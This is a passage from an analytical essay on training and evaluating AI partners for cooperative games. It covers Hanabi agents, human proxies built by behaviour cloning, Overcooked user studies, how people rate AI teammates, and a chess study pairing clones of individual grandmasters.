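The scoring rules may matter more. The other-play experiment let teams keep their points after a third strike, which happened in nine of the 20 games (45%). Under the published rules those nine games would have scored zero, so the average would have been at most 13.75, even if the other eleven had been perfect. Kantack doesn't say which rules the competition used. If it used the published ones, Cyclone's 16.5 is considerably more impressive than it looks beside 15.8.

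Cyclone's lead over the off-belief agent is better supported, because both played under the same rules with the same group of people. With the same assumption about how much scores vary, the margin of error is about 2.4 points, so a four-point lead is unlikely to be luck.

### What the win can't separate

Winning the competition shows that Cyclone was a good partner for strangers, but not that training with the clone made it one, because Cyclone differed from its rivals in other ways too. Hanabi players had chosen its twelve factors, including the habit of singling out playable cards, while Rainbow and the off-belief agent were neural networks that learned everything from games without people. Even the self-play version of Cyclone used the human convention, and it might have beaten them as well.

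A version of Cyclone trained by self-play would have settled this if it had been in the competition, but probably none took part. Johns Hopkins APL says that different teams developed the four in-house agents, which suggests that each team entered only one, and neither of the papers on Cyclone mentions a second version among the entrants.

The only direct comparison comes from games played during development. *Instructive artificial intelligence (AI) for human training, assistance, and explainability* reports that the self-play and complementary versions had identical average scores with people, although the team had expected the complementary version to do better. Only two people played, both very experienced, and the paper warns against generalising from their games. The comparison gives no evidence that the clone helped, but with so few games it could have missed a real difference.

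The competition provides even less evidence about the value of copying one particular person. The clone copied Kantack, but the testers were 21 other people, so whatever the agent learned from the clone that helped with them must have been something they shared with him. Johns Hopkins APL reports that adding the moves of 10,000 players later improved Cyclone's play with people significantly, but gives no scores.

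### A comparison that would settle it

To measure the effect of the training partner, a builder should change nothing else. Every version would be a Cyclone with the same factors, the same starting weights and the same number of training games. Four versions would be enough to separate the main explanations:

| Version of Cyclone | What its score, compared with the clone-trained version's, would show |
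|---|---|
| Trained with the clone | – |
| Trained with copies of itself | Whether training with the clone helps at all |
| The clone itself | Whether a complementary partner beats a similar one |
| Trained with a partner that makes random mistakes at the clone's rate | Whether the clone's human habits matter, or only its unpredictability |

The other-play experiment is a good model for the games. It compared an other-play agent with an ordinary self-play agent on the same 20 decks, which matters because some decks are nearly unwinnable. A different person played with each agent on a given deck, and the experiment alternated which agent people met first. The other-play agent scored higher on 15 decks, tied on two and scored lower on three. Luck would produce a result that good only about four times in a thousand.

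Alternating the order of the partners matters because people improve as they play. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021), 29 people played three games with the other-play agent and three with SmartBot, a program that follows hand-written rules. Scores were significantly higher in the second three games, whichever agent came first.

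That study also gives a reason to record more than the score. The two agents' scores did not differ significantly, yet people clearly preferred SmartBot and said they trusted and understood it more. In a later experiment with 241 people, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) found that other measures, including how varied an agent's actions were, predicted people's preferences better than the final score did. An agent that earns an extra point through moves that confuse its teammate may not be the better partner.

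The test would need more games than the competition had. With a standard deviation of 5.5 points and 42 games per agent, a comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least 3.4 points. Detecting a two-point difference with the same probability would take about 120 games per agent, or somewhat fewer if shared decks remove much of the variation.

To test whether a partner suits one person in particular, the builder could clone both Ana and Ben, train a partner for each clone, and have both people play with both partners. If Ana's partner scores 19 with Ana and 18 with Ben, Ana may simply be the better player. But if Ben's partner also scores a point more with Ben than with Ana, each partner has learned something that suits its own person. Detecting an average advantage of one point would take nearly 240 games for each of the four pairings, or about 950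 in all, which is a lot for two people to play.

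## Whether lessons from clones hold for real partners

A partner trained with Ana's clone has never played with Ana herself. Its good results with the clone may not carry over to her if the clone has faults, or to Ben if he plays differently. They also may not carry over to a game between Ana and Ben if the two behave differently together than with other people. The evidence on whether results carry over comes from several games, and little of it concerns clones of a single person.

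### Human proxies for Hanabi

For their Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge, Dizdarević and colleagues built four human proxies, two for two-player Hanabi and two for three-player. The proxies stay on the organisers' server, and each registered agent gets one run of 1,000 games with them, so nobody can train an agent against them in advance.

The proxies began as clones of an online community, trained on 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games. The two-player clones averaged 19.0 and 19.6 points when playing with copies of themselves, but scored zero in 11% and 18% of games. Clones trained on only 1,700 games from the same community nearly always scored zero.

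Reinforcement learning then turned each clone into a proxy. The proxy played with copies of itself, and training minimised

L = (1 − λ) L_RL + λ Σ τ(a) ln(τ(a) / π(a))

L_RL is the standard reinforcement learning loss, which is lower when the proxy scores higher. τ is the clone's policy, π is the proxy's, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how closely the proxy must follow the clone. The second term is a KL divergence, taken in the opposite direction from the one in the earlier formula for search. This direction penalises the proxy more heavily for dropping an action that people sometimes take. Suppose the clone discards with probability 0.9 and hints with probability 0.1, and the proxy lowers the probability of hinting to 0.001. The penalty is 0.37 in this direction, compared with 0.10 in the other.

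The finished two-player proxies averaged 22.6 and 23.0 points when playing with copies of themselves, and scored zero in at most one game in a thousand. In exchange, they matched fewer human actions on held-out games, 63% compared with 66% and 71% for the clones they came from. Kantack's similar figure of 64.2% was not measured on held-out data.

Dizdarević and colleagues also compared two habits of people and the proxies. The first is how much a player knows about a card when playing it, scored from 0 (neither colour nor number) to 1 (both). This averaged 0.44 in the human games and 0.43 and 0.44 in the proxies' games. The second is how often a player gives a hint when a token is available, which was 47% for people and 45% and 48% for the proxies.

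These averages would barely change if a clone lost a rare convention. A smaller clone of this community seems to have lost indirect reference, which accounts for about 4% of plays. If ordinary plays replaced all of these, the first measure would rise by less than 0.02. A stronger check would be to have people play with the proxies, which Dizdarević and colleagues describe as the ultimate validation and leave to future work.

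The table shows how agents performed with the two-player proxies. Fictitious co-play trains an agent with many artificial partners. The log loss is measured on human actions in held-out games.

| Agent | Human games used in training | Average score with the proxies | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | None | 21.0 | 1.33 |
| Best response to a clone | 1,858 | 19.4 | 10.82 |
| Fictitious co-play | None | 14.0 | 3.52 |
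| Other-play | None | 13.9 | 7.81 |
| Clone improved by reinforcement learning | 1,858 | 12.8 | 0.96 |
| Ordinary self-play | None | 10.2 | 12.60 |
| Clone | 1,858 | 2.1 | 0.86 |
| Best response to a clone of the full collection | About 100,000 | 22.6 | 5.00 |
| The proxies themselves | About 100,000 | 22.8 | 0.54 |

Predicting what people do and playing well with them are different skills. Among the agents with at most 1,858 human games, the plain clone predicted people best but was by far the worst partner, while the best response to a clone predicted people very badly but was the second-best partner.

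The best agent used no human games, but its score of 21.0 may be a poor guide to how it would do with people outside this community. An off-belief agent averaged about 12.5 with the laboratory staff in the competition that Cyclone won. That may have been a different version of the agent, and the competition's scoring rules are unclear. Still, a gap of more than eight points is a reason not to assume that these proxies represent people in general.

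### When a clone both trains and grades

Testing a partner with the same clone it was trained with is circular, because anything the partner learned from the clone's faults counts as good teamwork.

Suppose 20 candidate partners would each average 18 points with Ana, but their averages with her clone are off by random amounts with a standard deviation of one point. The candidate that does best with the clone will average about 19.9 points with it and still 18 with Ana. Reinforcement learning in effect compares far more than 20 candidates, so the clone could overstate the chosen partner's score by more.

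The remedy is to train a second clone on separate data and use it only for testing. If its errors are independent of the first clone's, the chosen partner will score 18 points with it on average, which is the correct score. But the clones can share faults that separate data won't fix, such as lacking a convention that the network can't learn. In the example, if the two clones' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the partner still scores about 18.9 points with the second clone, so testing with it removes only half of the exaggeration.

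The Hanabi results may include such an effect. The best response to a clone scored 19.4 with the proxies when the clone had learned from 1,858 games, and 22.6 when it had learned from the full collection. A clone trained on more data should imitate people better, so some of the gain is probably real. But the proxies were built from clones of the full collection, and the partner may also have learned to fit faults that the proxies inherited from those clones. Training the partner's clone on one half of the games and the proxies on the other would separate the two explanations, and each half would still contain about 50,000 games.

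Carroll and colleagues separated their training and testing clones in this way in Overcooked in 2019. Zhang, Liang and colleagues also did so in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), splitting the same recordings 70/30 and reserving the clone of the smaller part for evaluation. That clone had only three to five games per kitchen to learn from, so it may not closely resemble any real player.

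A log of one person's play makes the problem worse. Half of Kantack's log would be 188 decisions, or about 16 for each weight. Recording a second log a few weeks later would be better, and would also show whether the player's habits had changed.

Even a very good clone may match how someone plays their first game with a new partner better than how they play their tenth. In an Overcooked study in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), people made a larger share of the deliveries as they played more games with an agent, although the team's performance stayed level. A clone that does not learn between games would have kept its original share. The Hanabi proxies take their partner's earlier moves in the same game as input, but they carry nothing over from one game to the next.

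### The same agents with proxies and with people

Several Overcooked studies from 2026 tested agents with a cloned proxy and then with people. The proxies were cloned from Carroll and colleagues' recordings, and the people were not the ones recorded, so these studies also test how well a clone stands in for strangers.

Only one of these papers gives scores with both clones and real partners. In *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026) trained a two-level agent called IAD. The upper level chooses a "skill", such as a way of moving around the kitchen, and the lower level carries it out. An extra reward makes the skills differ, which gives the agent several distinct ways to respond to a partner. They compared IAD with HiPT, an earlier two-level agent. The table gives the average scores and IAD's lead as a percentage of HiPT's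 score. The human figures come from 24 people who each played with both agents.

| Kitchen | HiPT, IAD with the proxy | IAD's lead | HiPT, IAD with people | IAD's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 93, 149 | 60% | 80, 118 | 48% |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 66, 124 | 88% | 136, 198 | 46% |
| Coordination Ring | 78, 97 | 26% | 46, 60 | 30% |
| Counter Circuit | 35, 44 | 25% | 40, 63 | 58% |
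| Forced Coordination | 25, 35 | 41% | 20, 35 | 75% |

IAD came first in every kitchen with both the proxy and people, so testing with the proxy identified the right agent. The proxy scores were a poor guide to the size of the lead, though. IAD's lead with the proxy was largest in Asymmetric Advantages, where its lead with people was the second smallest, and smallest in Counter Circuit, where its lead with people was the second largest. (The paper's text gives the lead with people as 22% to 47%, which doesn't match its scores.) The study also can't show whether the proxy ranks other agents correctly. An agent trained by fictitious co-play came second with the proxy in all five kitchens, ahead of HiPT, but never played with people.

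*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested more agents with people. Its method penalises artificial partners for going near chosen situations in the game. The partners have to find ways round those situations, and the agent learns to work with all the detours. Forty people each played 35 one-minute games, one with each of seven agents in each of five kitchens. The new agent came first in every kitchen, with both people and the proxy. It also bumped into people least often per delivery, and participants rated their coordination with it highest.

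Zhang and colleagues had 73 people play one game with each of six agents, in one of two kitchens. Their own agent again came first with people in both kitchens, and it had the best average with the proxies across five kitchens.

In all three studies, the agent that did best with the proxy also did best with people. This is encouraging, but each time the winner was the researchers' own new method, sometimes by a wide margin, which even a crude test can detect. It is harder to tell whether proxies can rank agents of similar quality. Kang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues show the other agents' scores only in charts, so the lower places are difficult to compare exactly.

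This matters for studies that test agents only with a human proxy. In *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides*, Trivedi, Sharma and Parkes (2026) improved ordinary cloning by having the agent generate a short description of what it is trying to do and act on it. With a human proxy in Cramped Room, this raised the average score by 31%, from 116 to 152. The improved clone may well be a better partner for people too, but the results from Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the gain with real people could be much smaller or much larger.

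### One clone, many clones or none

Researchers disagree about whom an agent should practise with before it meets people. Their methods rest on different assumptions about how people vary.

Training with a clone of one person, as Kantack did, works if the agent will only play with that person and their habits stay the same. For strangers, it works only if they share the habits that matter, such as singling out playable cards. This is plausible because people differ less from each other than from an agent trained only by playing with itself. But one person's log can't be used to tell which of their habits are common, so the agent learns to rely on the private ones too.

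Separate clones of many people would let the agent practise with a range of habits. It would then search for the policy with the highest average score

(1/n) Σ J(π, cᵢ)

where c₁ to cₙ are the clones. Unlike a single pooled clone, separate clones don't blend incompatible habits. With them, an agent that remembers earlier turns can work out which kind of partner it has and adjust. The assumption is that new partners will resemble someone in the collection. Player vectors would make such a collection cheap, since Maia4All already stores 1,100 chess players this way. But the proxies in the Hanabi challenge and in Overcooked are pooled clones, so none of these results tests the idea.

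Others use no human data at all. Strouse and colleagues proposed fictitious co-play in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021). It works in three steps:

1. Train several agents by self-play, each from a different random start.
2. Save copies of each agent from early, middle and late in its training.
3. Freeze all the copies and train a new agent to score well with them on average.

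The different starts produce different conventions, and the early copies stand in for unskilled partners. The method therefore assumes that people vary mainly in skill and in which workable convention they use. But a beginner is not much like a half-trained network, because even someone who has never played Overcooked knows that soup goes in a dish.

Zhang and colleagues' method is a direct successor. It trains both the artificial partners and the new agent in many randomly generated kitchens instead of one. The agent also has to predict what the kitchen will look like a moment later, which requires anticipating its partner. The researchers could estimate a partner's skill from the agent's internal state. People in the group with the highest estimates reported the most experience with the game on average.

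More variety among the partners doesn't guarantee a better agent. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the partners in each collection differed in the actions they chose in the same situation. Their own collection scored 0.30, about the same as ordinary fictitious co-play at 0.31. Two methods designed to increase variety scored 0.34 and 0.43, but the agents trained with them did worse with people. Variety probably helps only if it includes the ways people differ.

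In Hanabi, artificial partners can miss the conventions people use. The fictitious co-play agent in the challenge trained with 144 partners, four copies from each of 36 training runs, but averaged only 14.0 with the human proxies. A best response to a single clone, which was fitted to 1,858 human games, averaged 19.4. In Overcooked, two cooks can go round a counter clockwise or anticlockwise, and a few dozen training runs may well cover both. A hint in Hanabi can mean almost anything, so 36 runs are unlikely to produce the conventions that a particular community uses.

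Off-belief learning beat both, so human data isn't essential. It succeeds by staying close to the literal meaning of hints rather than by guessing which codes people might have. In the three-player game, where the researchers had no off-belief agent to test, a best response to a clone scored 11.9 and fictitious co-play 11.6, so the clone's advantage almost disappeared. The three-player clone learned from only 1,221 games, and the three-player game is harder.

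None of the three Overcooked studies had people play with an agent trained alongside a clone, so they don't show whether the newer methods would beat the one Carroll and colleagues used in 2019. Ana, who already has a log, could also combine the approaches by training an agent with artificial partners first and then with her clone.

### Scores and what people like

All these comparisons rank agents by score, but people may rank them differently. In *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) had 241 people play Hanabi with two agents each, drawn at random from a set of eight. They played four games with one agent and then four with the other, without knowing which agents they had. The first game with each agent was for practice. Participants earned an extra dollar for every point of their average score, so they had a reason to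 care about it.

After each block, participants rated statements such as "I understand the bot's intentions" on a seven-point scale. The researchers added up six of the answers to get a teamwork rating. The rating's correlation with the team's score was 0.35, so the score accounts for about 12% of the variation in ratings. One of the eight agents moved at random, and almost any measure can distinguish such an agent from the rest. Without that agent, the correlation fell to 0.20, or 4% of the variation.

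Some measurements from games between agents predicted the ratings a little better than the team's score did, though none predicted them well. The best was how strongly an agent's action was related to its partner's next one. Its correlation with the ratings was 0.52 with the random agent included and 0.33 without it. The comparison may understate how well the team's score predicts ratings. If the researchers used each participant's average score, it came from only three games and depended heavily on the cards, while the measurements between agents were averaged over hundreds of games.

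The participants reacted strongly to obvious mistakes. They could press a button when a move seemed questionable, and 43% of the presses after the agent played a card were for a card that it had enough information to identify as unplayable. Such plays made up only about 1% of the agents' actions in games with each other. Siu and colleagues also estimate that the teamwork rating falls by nine points for each additional percentage point of the agent's actions that discard a card it could have identified as playable. But apart from the random agent, no agent did this in more than about half a percent of its actions, so the estimate extrapolates well beyond the data.

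The agents trained by off-belief learning received some of the highest ratings, while the two agents that did best when paired with a variety of other agents received low ratings. The study left out agents that imitate people because their developers had not released them, so it doesn't show whether people like playing with clones or with partners trained on clones.

In Zhang and colleagues' Overcooked study, by contrast, the agent with the highest score was also the one people found most adaptable and least frustrating. Score and preference can agree, but a builder can't infer one from the other. Testing with a clone gives only the score, so Ana still has to play with her partner and say what she thinks of it.

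### Clones of people who play each other

A clone might copy someone accurately and still fail to show how they behave with a particular person. *Amadeus*, from September 2026, tested this with eight leading chess grandmasters, including Magnus Carlsen, Hikaru Nakamura and Fabiano Caruana. It fitted each player's model only to games against people outside the group, then had the models play each other. It compared the results with 1,609 real games between the eight, with 25 to 131 games for each of the 28 pairs, all kept out of all training.

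The paper trained its own general chess model, because existing ones might have learned from the games it wanted to hide. It then adapted this model to the players in two ways:

- The vector method replaces the model's rating vector with a player vector and keeps everything else frozen.
- The re-ranking method takes the five moves that the general model considers most likely. A second network describes each move with 32 numbers, and the model raises or lowers the move's probability according to how well they match 32 numbers for the player.

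In both cases, a chess engine then made poor moves less likely. It divided a move's relative probability by about seven if the move was one pawn worse than the best of the five. Each pair of models played 10,000 games.

*Amadeus* compared simulated and real games using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. Suppose Carlsen had won 30% of his real games with Caruana, drawn 50% and lost 20%, and the models produced 40%, 45% and 15%. The differences are 10, 5 and 5 percentage points, so the distance is half of 20 points, or 0.10. The paper calculated this distance for results and for families of openings, such as the Sicilian Defence.

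| | General model for both players | Vector | Re-ranking | Both methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance in results | 0.16 | 0.150 | 0.163 | 0.152 |
| Rank of the correct identities, results | – | 143 | 8,096 | 1,625 |
| Distance in openings | 0.55 | 0.537 | 0.437 | 0.444 |
| Rank of the correct identities, openings | – | 1,789 | 1 | 1 |

The vector method brought the results somewhat closer to the real ones and the openings only slightly closer. Re-ranking made the openings much more realistic, improving them for 27 of the 28 pairs, but did not improve the results. Combining the methods kept most of both gains, although the combination was devised only after the separate methods had been evaluated.

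The ranks help test whether adaptation made the models more like individual players or only more like grandmasters in general. There are 8! = 40,320 ways to assign eight models to eight names. For each one, the paper compared the simulated games with the real games of the players whose names the models were given. With re-ranking, the correct assignment gave the closest match in openings, with a distance of 0.437 compared with an average of 0.580 over all assignments. The general model's distance was 0.55, so using the wrong player's model was usually worse than using the general model. For game results, the correct assignment ranked only 8,096th with re-ranking, which is little evidence that the models captured individual players. It ranked 143rd with the vector method, in the top 0.4%, though a better estimate of each player's strength might be enough to explain that.

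Some of the remaining distance is due to small samples, because a few dozen real games would differ by chance from 10,000 simulated ones even if a pair's models were perfect. *Amadeus* estimates that chance alone would produce a distance in openings of about 0.38 for the general model and 0.32 for re-ranking. About half of the apparent improvement from 0.55 to 0.44 may therefore reflect that the adapted models' openings are easier to match with a small sample. The identity test is stronger evidence than the size of the improvement.

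The improvement in openings also seems to come from each player's separate habits. Adapting only one player in each pair lowered the distance by 0.053 or 0.066, depending on which one, and adapting both lowered it by 0.118, almost exactly the sum of the two. A simple table of the openings each player chooses against outsiders might have done nearly as well, but the paper doesn't include that comparison. The models also can't resign or agree to a draw, as real grandmasters often do, which limits how realistic their results can be.

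Clones of individual players therefore reproduced part of what happens when those players meet, mainly which openings they reach, and little or nothing of the rest. It isn't clear how much of what they missed is due to imperfect clones and how much to something specific to the pair, such as a line one player prepared for the other.

Chess is also an easier case than a cooperative game, because Carlsen's opening works whether or not his opponent knows what he intends. In Hanabi, Ana and Ben may have settled on a meaning for a hint that neither uses with anyone else, and their games with other people would not show it. A Hanabi version of the experiment would clone each of them from those games, pair the clones, and compare the clones' games with the ones Ana and Ben played together. The most informative figure would be how often a play fails just after a hint, because clones that copy each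 player well could still fail to reproduce how the pair uses hints.
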